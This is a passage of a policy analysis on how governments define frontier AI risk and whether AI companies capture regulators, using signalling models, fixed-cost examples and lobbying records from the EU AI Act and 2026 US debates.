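Regulators can also use companies' knowledge without first acquiring it themselves. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a limit on smoke, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them, and usually keep records that an inspector can check.

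Rules that prescribe a method work best when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. Rules that set a required result need a regulator who can measure that result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for industries that meet neither condition, and frontier AI seems to be one of them. Training methods change within months, and a regulator cannot count the catastrophes that a safeguard has prevented.

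American food regulators turned to this approach partly because inspectors could not detect most microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Under rules from 1996, a meat processor must identify the hazards at each stage of production and find the points where it can control them. It must set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record its response when something exceeds the limit. The processor does not need advance approval for its plan, but it breaks the rules if the plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

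In the chemical industry, the government kept more control over what counted as a hazard. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress told the federal workplace safety agency to list the dangerous chemicals its new rules would cover. Firms using more than a set amount of them had to work out what could go wrong in their plants. Massachusetts, by contrast, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan or show it to the public. The value of a management-based rule therefore depends heavily on who chooses the hazards and whether anyone enforces the plan.

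In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the approach to AI. They compare prescriptive rules to roadside guardrails, which are unsuited to a technology that moves in unpredictable directions. A leash allows movement but protects other people only if somebody holds it. The safety frameworks that California now requires resemble the plans that meat processors and chemical firms must write. In an earlier version of their article (2001), Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that this kind of regulation moves discretion over policy from the government to the firm.

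They leave the choice of goal outside their analysis, though. In a footnote to the 2003 article they take the purpose of a regulation as given, and elsewhere they assume that the government understands its objectives in general terms even if it cannot measure them well. Their theory gives a good reason to let a developer decide how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not to let it decide whether the law should cover discrimination.

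### Proposals for frontier AI

The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues combined several of these ideas for AI. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards. Enforcement could eventually include licences for the riskiest models. Developers could try out safety practices with academics and civil society, and the successful ones might later become law. The process would include at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. This group is broader than the one that wrote the paper, and broader than those in the private meetings that critics worry about.

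*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start mostly with principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and add more detailed rules, such as a particular testing protocol, as the government gains expertise. Principles are easier to adapt to new models, but rules are easier to enforce. The paper also recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply the principles.

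Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice, which makes it easier to dispute. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That last assumption is doubtful for official risk definitions. An official who could not have written a good test for dangerous virology skills may also fail to notice that a company's test is too easy. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong, and one of their three main recommendations is to build up government expertise quickly.

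Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, instead of to individual models. They argue that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. On this view, the first official definition is provisional, and the reports that companies must file under it help officials write a better one. Whether the second definition improves on the first will depend on what the reports cover. A regulator who asks only about cyberattacks and weapons will learn very little about whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

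### How much a biased adviser can tell a regulator

Everyone in this debate accepts that companies have their own interests. A model from economics can be used to calculate how much a regulator can still learn from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who knows something a decision-maker does not and wants a somewhat different decision. The expert faces no direct penalty for anything they say, and the decision-maker cannot check it. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through a numerical version of the model that fits a dispute over a threshold.

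Suppose a law covers AI models whose dangerous skill reaches a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The company knows which threshold is best for the public but wants one 0.1 higher, so that the law covers fewer models. The regulator knows that the company wants this, but knows only that every level is equally likely to be the best threshold. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the one it wants, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

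If the company and the regulator never talk, the regulator's best choice is the middle of the scale, 0.5. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The regulator could ask the company for the exact figure. If she believed the answer, the company would report 0.6 whenever the best level was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the company would add 0.2 instead, and she would have to subtract more. She therefore can't rely on any exact report, but she can rely on a vague one in which the company says only "low" or "high" and she chooses the middle of the range that word covers.

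The dividing line between "low" and "high" cannot be at 0.5. The regulator would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a company that knew the best level was 0.45 would want 0.55. Since 0.55 is closer to 0.75, it would say "high" when the truth was "low". The line has to be at a point, *t*, where the company is indifferent between the two words. For "low" the regulator chooses *t*/2, and for "high" she chooses (1 + *t*)/2. The company wants *t* + 0.1, which must lie exactly halfway between them:

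*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2]

The solution is *t* = 0.3. The regulator therefore chooses 0.15 when she hears "low" and 0.65 when she hears "high". At the dividing line, the company wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of these values. It prefers 0.15 below the line and 0.65 above it, so it has no reason to lie.

The regulator still doesn't know where in the range the best level lies. For a range of width *w*, her average loss is *w*²/12. The lower range is 0.3 wide and comes up 30% of the time, and the upper range is 0.7 wide and comes up 70% of the time. Her overall loss is therefore (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or about 0.031. Talking to a company she knows is biased has reduced her loss by more than 60%.

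A third word, such as "medium", would not help. The same indifference condition makes each range 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2. If the company's bias were 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit, and the regulator would learn nothing from the company's advice.

| Situation | Threshold chosen | Regulator's average loss | Company's average loss |
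|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Dialogue, regulator allows for the bias | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Regulator can verify the exact level | The best level | 0 | 0.010 |
| Regulator believes an inflated report | The best level plus 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 |

The regulator in this model loses detail, but the company does not mislead her on average. When she hears "low", the best level is as likely to be below 0.15 as above it, and the same is true of 0.65 when she hears "high". The company's bias makes the threshold less accurate for both sides without moving its average in the company's favour. The company would be better off if the regulator could verify the exact level, so even a self-interested developer has a reason to welcome independent testing.

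### What the model leaves out

If companies systematically push official definitions in their own direction, the basic model must be leaving something out. One explanation may be that the regulator does not notice the company's bias. The company then gets exactly what it wants every time, as in the last row of the table. This regulator's average loss is still smaller than that of the regulator who allows for the bias, because she gets a precise figure with only a small, constant error. Distortion alone therefore does not prove that dialogue has made the public worse off. But the loss from believing the company grows with the square of the bias, and once the company wants a threshold more than about 0.29 too high, a regulator who believes it does worse than one who never asked.

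A regulator may also know the best threshold and still not choose it. If her institute can test new models only with the companies' permission, she may accept a higher threshold to keep that access. Better evidence would not solve this problem, though a legal right to examine the models might.

Other departures from the model favour dialogue. Companies can often provide evidence that outsiders can check, such as a test that another laboratory can repeat. Economists usually analyse such evidence separately from unverifiable talk, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, and assume that the expert can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Blume and colleagues also describe work showing that an extra round of talks can leave both sides better off in almost every case. In theory, a regulator can learn the exact truth from two informed experts with opposite biases. This supports tripartism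 only if the public-interest group has the company's information, because a group that knows nothing about the AI model cannot correct the company's claims about it.

The model also assumes that the company knows how dangerous its system is. A developer may sincerely misjudge this, and then even an honest report will mislead the regulator.

The model's most important limitation for official risk definitions is that it starts after someone has chosen what to measure. Both sides already agree that they are setting a threshold for, say, skill in virology, and on the scale they will use. The regulator can correct for a company that wants the threshold too high, but she can't correct in the same way for one that has persuaded her to measure virology and not fraud, because no position on the virology scale represents fraud. Epistemic capture could occur in this choice of what to measure, even if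 the regulator treats every figure she receives with suspicion.

A government could reduce this risk by first deciding which harms belong on the list, with advice from doctors, police, unions and people whom AI has already harmed, and then asking developers how to measure each one. Congress similarly required a list of dangerous chemicals before firms made their plans. The two decisions could never be fully separate, since a developer may be the first to see a danger that nobody has named. An official who would not let companies suggest new categories might not hear about that danger until after the model's release.

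## The view that safety rules are sought to burden rivals

A developer that warns officials about catastrophe may profit from the resulting rules. People who hold this view think leading AI companies stress extreme dangers to obtain rules on testing, auditing and licensing that only they can afford to follow. Officials who rely on those companies would then define AI risk too broadly, and smaller developers would suffer most.

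The most prominent person to make this accusation is David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, by a legal scholar, argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the firms that already lead it. Those firms gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

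### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the theory behind this view in a 1983 magazine article. Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains that the theory is named after two groups that supported limits on alcohol sales, Baptists for religious reasons and bootleggers because they made money selling alcohol illegally. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the limits, and the bootleggers gained customers. The two groups didn't have to meet or agree about anything else.

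Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* cites the weavers of thirteenth-century London as an example of an industry that wanted regulation. They obtained protection through a provision in Magna Carta on cloth woven in the realm. According to a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), such industries want, among other things, protection from competition and technological change. A carefully designed rule can provide this while citizens believe that it serves only the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his idea "perhaps novel but crude".

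The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people in an industry may share their concerns, but argues that this doesn't change the results. It also says that advocates change how officials understand a new field by making some descriptions of a problem seem legitimate and pushing others aside. This is close to epistemic capture, except that the advocates persuade officials and the companies benefit.

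The analogy is imperfect because a bootlegger ignores the limits on alcohol sales, while an AI developer has to obey the rule it asks for. The developer gains only if the rule hurts its rivals more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Yandle's theory also explains only why a rule attracts support, not whether the danger is real; alcohol could ruin families even if bootleggers welcomed the law.

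### How a fixed cost favours the larger firm

Suppose a new rule requires every AI developer to run safety tests, hire an auditor and keep records. This costs each developer $20 million a year, regardless of size. One developer has annual sales of $10 billion and another has $100 million, and both had a 15% profit margin before the rule. These figures are invented.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
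| Annual sales | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.2% | 20% |
| Profit after the rule | $1.48 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The small firm has to raise its prices, find a partner or leave the market. If the rule instead cost every firm 0.2% of its sales, the small firm would pay only $200,000 and could carry on.

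The large firm has still lost $20 million, and at a 15% profit margin it needs about $133 million in extra sales to earn that back. If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large firm gains $15 million and is still $5 million worse off. If two such rivals close, it is $10 million better off. A large developer therefore has a commercial reason to want the rule only if it expects the rule to remove enough competition to more than make up for its own loss.

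The result changes if the rule exempts firms with sales of $500 million or less. The small firm then pays nothing and keeps its customers, while the large firm loses $20 million a year. The firms most at risk are then those with sales just above $500 million.

Sacks also makes a version of this argument in which the fixed cost applies to each model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his claim that big laboratories can absorb such costs especially well when they sell a single family of models. He argued that the same costs would not work for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. A company with 40 such models might have to pay for 40 sets of tests.

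### Why AI may be exposed to this kind of capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in a 2025 article, *AI safety and regulatory capture*, that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. The R Street essay draws two reasons for this from recent research. The first is public alarm, which makes politicians want to act quickly. The essay cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% said the same of its benefits. The second is that officials need the industry's expertise to write the rules, including the legal categories of developer and user. A company that helps draft those categories could place the cost on other firms.

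R Street also suggests that competitive pressure may lead firms to look to the state for protection. It reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

These conditions make capture easier but do not determine its direction. A company that knows more than the regulator can use that advantage to get a heavy rule that ruins its rivals or a light one that spares itself. Public alarm favours the heavy rule, but low prices give a developer a reason to avoid any new cost. The requests companies have made are a better guide to which rule they want.

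### What the companies asked for in 2026

By mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan to regulate frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

The companies disagreed about how much power the government should have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed compulsory testing of models above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release only because of those risks. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded body of technical experts under government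 oversight, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI, the existing American testing institute, but did not address whether CAISI should be able to block a release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves. He told them to stop seeking a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to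 slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He said "I think this is becoming a panic" about the fears about AI in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Suspicion also came from people who favour regulation, because a general slowdown can benefit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but observed that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public.

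On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and slower development at the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help make the next one. *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and VandeHei and Allen summarise his objection as rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

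One would expect the timing and the shared message if the theory is right, but also if the people who run these companies are frightened by what they are building. The details of the proposals are better evidence.

Some of those details don't suit a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from being sued, and that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one. The first position directly answers Sacks's September complaint about product liability, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic has also accepted some delays unilaterally. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day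 wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The gap fits both explanations. A critic could say that the company is asking for more restraint from its rivals than it will accept itself. But a developer that waits 90 days alone falls behind those that don't, so even one that sincerely wants a long wait has good reason to ask for a law.

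### Replies to the accusation

The main reply is that the rules exempt small firms. The plans that the three chief executives had published by mid-July were all aimed at the most powerful models, and California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that adapts a small model for hospitals would fall well below both thresholds. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the large firm loses money and gains no customers.

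The reply is weaker for thresholds based on computing power. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover far more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue threshold avoids much of this problem. But safety advocates may not want to keep every exemption. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and customise with few safeguards. If legislators extend the rules to these models for safety reasons, Sacks's point about fixed costs becomes much stronger.

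Companies have also opposed many of the rules that supposedly serve them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it was written for the most expensive models. Pielemeier and colleagues found that in 2026 Meta rejected government review before release and argued that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. Meta could pay for the tests more easily than almost any other company, so if fixed costs alone determined its position, it would have supported review. Anthropic fits the accusation better, since it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws mainly required transparency.

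Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for Anthropic. They compete with the models leading companies sell, so a company that wanted to shut out rivals would have reason to restrict them. OpenAI and Google signed a 2026 letter supporting them. Anthropic did not, as BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports, although Amodei agreed that such models strengthen competition. Not signing a letter is weak evidence of wanting a ban, but it is a difference between companies that general talk of "Big Tech" hides.

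The accusers have commercial interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors, and when LeCun made his accusation, Meta was giving away open models that strict rules might have restricted. Cohere, a smaller developer that sells AI to businesses, told the US government in 2025 to avoid "one-size-fits-all" approaches. Commercial interests don't refute the accusers' argument about costs or Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons.

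Critics of public regulation also have to say what should replace it. R Street prefers private bodies that compete to set and enforce standards, and expects a careless one to lose its reputation and its customers. It offers credit-rating agencies as an example, but they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Reputation works best when mistakes show up early and often, so it works less well against catastrophes, which are rare and show up late.

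### How the wording of a rule can separate the two views

The first view, that dialogue lets companies set the categories, predicts official risk definitions that are too narrow, with costly harms left out and thresholds set high. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about this kind of outcome, in which capture leaves AI with weak rules or none. If companies want to burden their rivals, we would instead expect them to push for long lists of dangers, low thresholds and few exemptions. Researchers can check both predictions against drafts and final texts.

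Suppose a draft law covers ten companies and requires tests for biological weapons and discrimination. Large developers would be narrowing the definition of risk if they asked the legislature to drop the discrimination tests and cover only five companies. If they asked it to cover fifty companies and add tests they already run, they would be broadening the definition, and most of the added cost would fall on small firms. As with any charge of capture, researchers would still need an independent standard for how broad the definition should be.

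By this test, the 2026 plans so far give little support to the view that companies seek safety rules to burden rivals. The plans cover few developers, and Amodei's June plan would let the government block a model for only four kinds of risk, which don't include discrimination or ordinary fraud. Pielemeier and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Google's approaches as covering more kinds of risk, so the companies don't all want the same risks covered.

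A company could also narrow one part of a definition and broaden another. It might ask regulators to list only the dangers it already tests for and to require every competitor, however small, to run the same tests. The definition would then cover too few harms and too many companies, so researchers have to compare both the harms and the companies covered with what companies requested.

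## What companies ask for in lobbying records and consultations

Researchers need a record of what a company asked for before they can compare it with a final rule. Lobbying disclosures and registers of meetings mostly show how much a company spent and whom it met. Documents that officials release on request and submissions to public consultations are more useful because they contain the company's arguments and sometimes its proposed wording.

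### What each kind of record contains

Companies that employ federal lobbyists in the United States report quarterly on how much they spent, which bills and topics they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to give their position, so an entry for "AI safety standards" would look the same whether a company wanted strict standards, weak ones or none. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's topics for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

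The EU's transparency register gives lobbying budgets, and members of the European Parliament and senior Commission officials register their meetings. The meeting entries name the subject but not what anyone said about it. Anyone can ask the Commission for its minutes and the papers it received, but *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's critical investigation of lobbying on the AI Act, points out that these requests don't cover meetings held by members of Parliament. The group got some company papers from the Swedish government instead.

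Released documents are the most revealing records, but they often come out too late for anyone to respond. OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the AI Act in September 2022. The public first saw it on 20 June 2023, six days after the Parliament voted on its version of the law.

Consultation submissions and most company letters on American state bills become public sooner. But companies write them knowing that customers, journalists and rivals will read them, and may ask for other things in private.

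### Spending on lobbying and elections

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly less than that in the whole first half of the year. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian news site Digi.no that cites the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its half-year spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years.

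The newest figures for the two smaller companies are available only as part of a combined total. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from an American watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the separate figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million. The two sources evidently count spending differently, so subtracting one's figures from the other's would not give a reliable figure for any single company.

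Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Much of the lobbyists' work has nothing to do with AI risk. Google and Microsoft also lobby on trade and taxes, and a company's total doesn't separate that work from lobbying on safety rules.

Election spending shows more about which way companies want policy to move, because the groups that spend the money publish their aims. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In the 2026 midterms, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found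 that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

That total combines two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

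The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks across all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost.

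The money therefore gives some evidence about how strict companies and their executives want the rules to be, which they disagree on. It gives hardly any evidence about which harms they want the rules to cover. A donor who wants to stop the RAISE Act could think that its definition of risk is wrong, that states should leave AI to Congress, or that compliance would cost too much.

### OpenAI's requests to the EU in 2022

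OpenAI's paper on the AI Act is much more precise. It concerns the Act's "high-risk" category, which is separate from the systemic risk that legislators added later. The high-risk category mostly covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, and systems in it must meet strict requirements, such as traceability and human oversight. In 2022 legislators were debating whether models that people can use for almost anything also belonged there.

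In June of that year, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, the employees were concerned that officials would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. Three months later, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper with proposed wording to the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states.

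OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. The French government, which then chaired the Council, had proposed to exempt a provider that ruled out such uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. A provider that never looked would have no reason to expect any, and would keep its exemption.

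That is a good objection, and an official who had never run such a system might not have thought of it. The remedy was also convenient for OpenAI, which proposed exempting any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The company wrote that it already did these things. Its proposal would have made a developer's existing practice the legal standard, as later happened with safety frameworks in California, but in this case meeting the standard would have exempted the developer from the heavier duties.

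The paper made three other main requests:

- The Parliament's draft would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI wanted to delete this and rely on the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content.
- Providers had to have a system assessed again after a substantial change. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that improved safety, with a duty to reverse any that turned out to cause harm.
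- The entries on employment and education should cover only uses with a material effect on someone's opportunities. Otherwise, OpenAI feared, they might include a model that helped to draft a job advertisement or an exam question.

All four requests would have made the high-risk category narrower or its duties lighter. This fits the view that companies seek narrow definitions and is hard to reconcile with the view that they want heavy rules to burden rivals. However, OpenAI also supported a faster procedure for adding new high-risk uses to the list, and one for removing uses that had proved safe.

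In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a warning he later withdrew. Perrigo contrasts the lobbying with the company's public calls for regulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now was more critical, saying that OpenAI boasts about its safety measures but refuses when anyone proposes making them a legal minimum.

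The two positions are logically compatible, since someone can believe that GPT-3 was harmless enough to leave alone and that much stronger models need a licence. Still, a company that wants strict rules only for models stronger than its current ones doesn't yet have to pay to comply with them. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had changed a lot since, and that the company had supported the Parliament's later decision to regulate "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, as a separate category.

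### Lobbying over foundation models in 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, two months after OpenAI's paper. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. In March 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk.

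Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year up to mid-October. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Over the whole period, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. At the Commission, 84 of 97 senior-level meetings on AI were with industry, 12 with civil society and 1 with academics.

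These counts show only that access was unequal. The released papers show some of what the companies did with it. According to minutes of a March meeting with the Commission, Microsoft asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Under that approach, a hospital that used a model to sort patients would have duties, while the model's developer would have few or none.

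Under the Parliament's text of June 2023, general-purpose systems would not automatically count as high-risk, but providers of foundation models would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final law in closed meetings, and companies sent member states detailed amendments. Meta's amendments filled a 134-page document of a kind that few charities could produce. It copied the negotiators' table comparing the three institutions' drafts and added a column headed "Meta's suggestion".

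Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that companies had not put on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

The environment is the clearest case of a named harm that later disappeared from the list of risks. Google and Meta objected to reporting on the environmental impact of their models, and Microsoft wanted to report on "energy efficiency" instead. The final Act's definition of systemic risk names neither the environment nor democracy, though its reference to society at large could cover both. Providers must also document how much energy a model uses. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the companies as objecting to the reporting duty. In the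 papers it quotes, no company asks for the environment to be removed from the list of risks, so those papers alone can't explain why it was.

The companies also had allies in government. In October 2022, the US government warned that risk-management duties would be "very burdensome" for every provider of general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). By late 2023, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models. France had hopes for its own developer, Mistral, which was advised by Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

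Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the negotiations ended, and its closing section described the Act as toothless. The final law was stricter than the group had feared. It imposes some duties on all providers of general-purpose models, with certain exemptions for open-source models, and more on providers whose models pose systemic risk.

### Comparing requests with the final text

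Researchers can test claims about influence by splitting each company paper into individual requests and checking each one against the adopted law. They should also record which draft each request responded to and whether it would change which harms or companies the law covers or what duties it imposes. The table does this for seven requests on the AI Act.

| Request | In the 2024 Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
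| OpenAI, 2022: general-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | They are not, but their providers have separate duties | Partly |
| OpenAI, 2022: take human-like generated text off the high-risk list | It is not on the list, and labelling rules apply | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2022: limit the employment and education entries to uses with a material effect | Systems that don't materially influence decisions are exempt, unless they profile people | Mostly |
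| OpenAI, 2022: no new assessment after safety improvements | No general exception for them | No |
| Microsoft, 2023: no compulsory role for independent experts | Providers must evaluate models with systemic risk but may do it themselves | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023: no copyright disclosure | Providers must publish a summary of their training content | No |
| Google, 2023: no separate tier for the most advanced models | Models with systemic risk form such a tier | No |

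The companies got roughly half of what they asked for in the requests covered here, but this is not a success rate, because a different selection of requests would give a different result. The outcome is also more mixed than Perrigo could report in June 2023, when a campaigner said of one deleted amendment that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That comment referred to the Parliament's negotiating position, and the law changed again before it was adopted.

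Even a perfect match would not prove that a company caused the wording. Suppose the final law contains six of a developer's ten requests. If three of the six were already in the draft when the developer wrote, and universities had asked for another two, the developer's request could have been decisive for only one. To identify it, researchers need the earlier drafts and everyone else's submissions, including opponents'. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was one opponent in the dispute over general-purpose AI. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued for regulating such systems and recommended its own version of the articles that OpenAI wanted to loosen.

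Companies can also adjust their requests to match a draft law. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft circulated an "updated position" asking legislators to focus on only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. If so, Microsoft's request resembles the final law at least partly because the company adapted the request to the negotiations. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft had privileged access, but not that it invented the tier.

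A failed request can also hide influence. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, but they kept it. They had also been considering regular independent audits for the models in it, which the final Act doesn't require. Google's opposition may have helped to remove the audits, but a simple table of requests would show only that its request to reject the tier failed.

### Submissions to the US AI Action Plan

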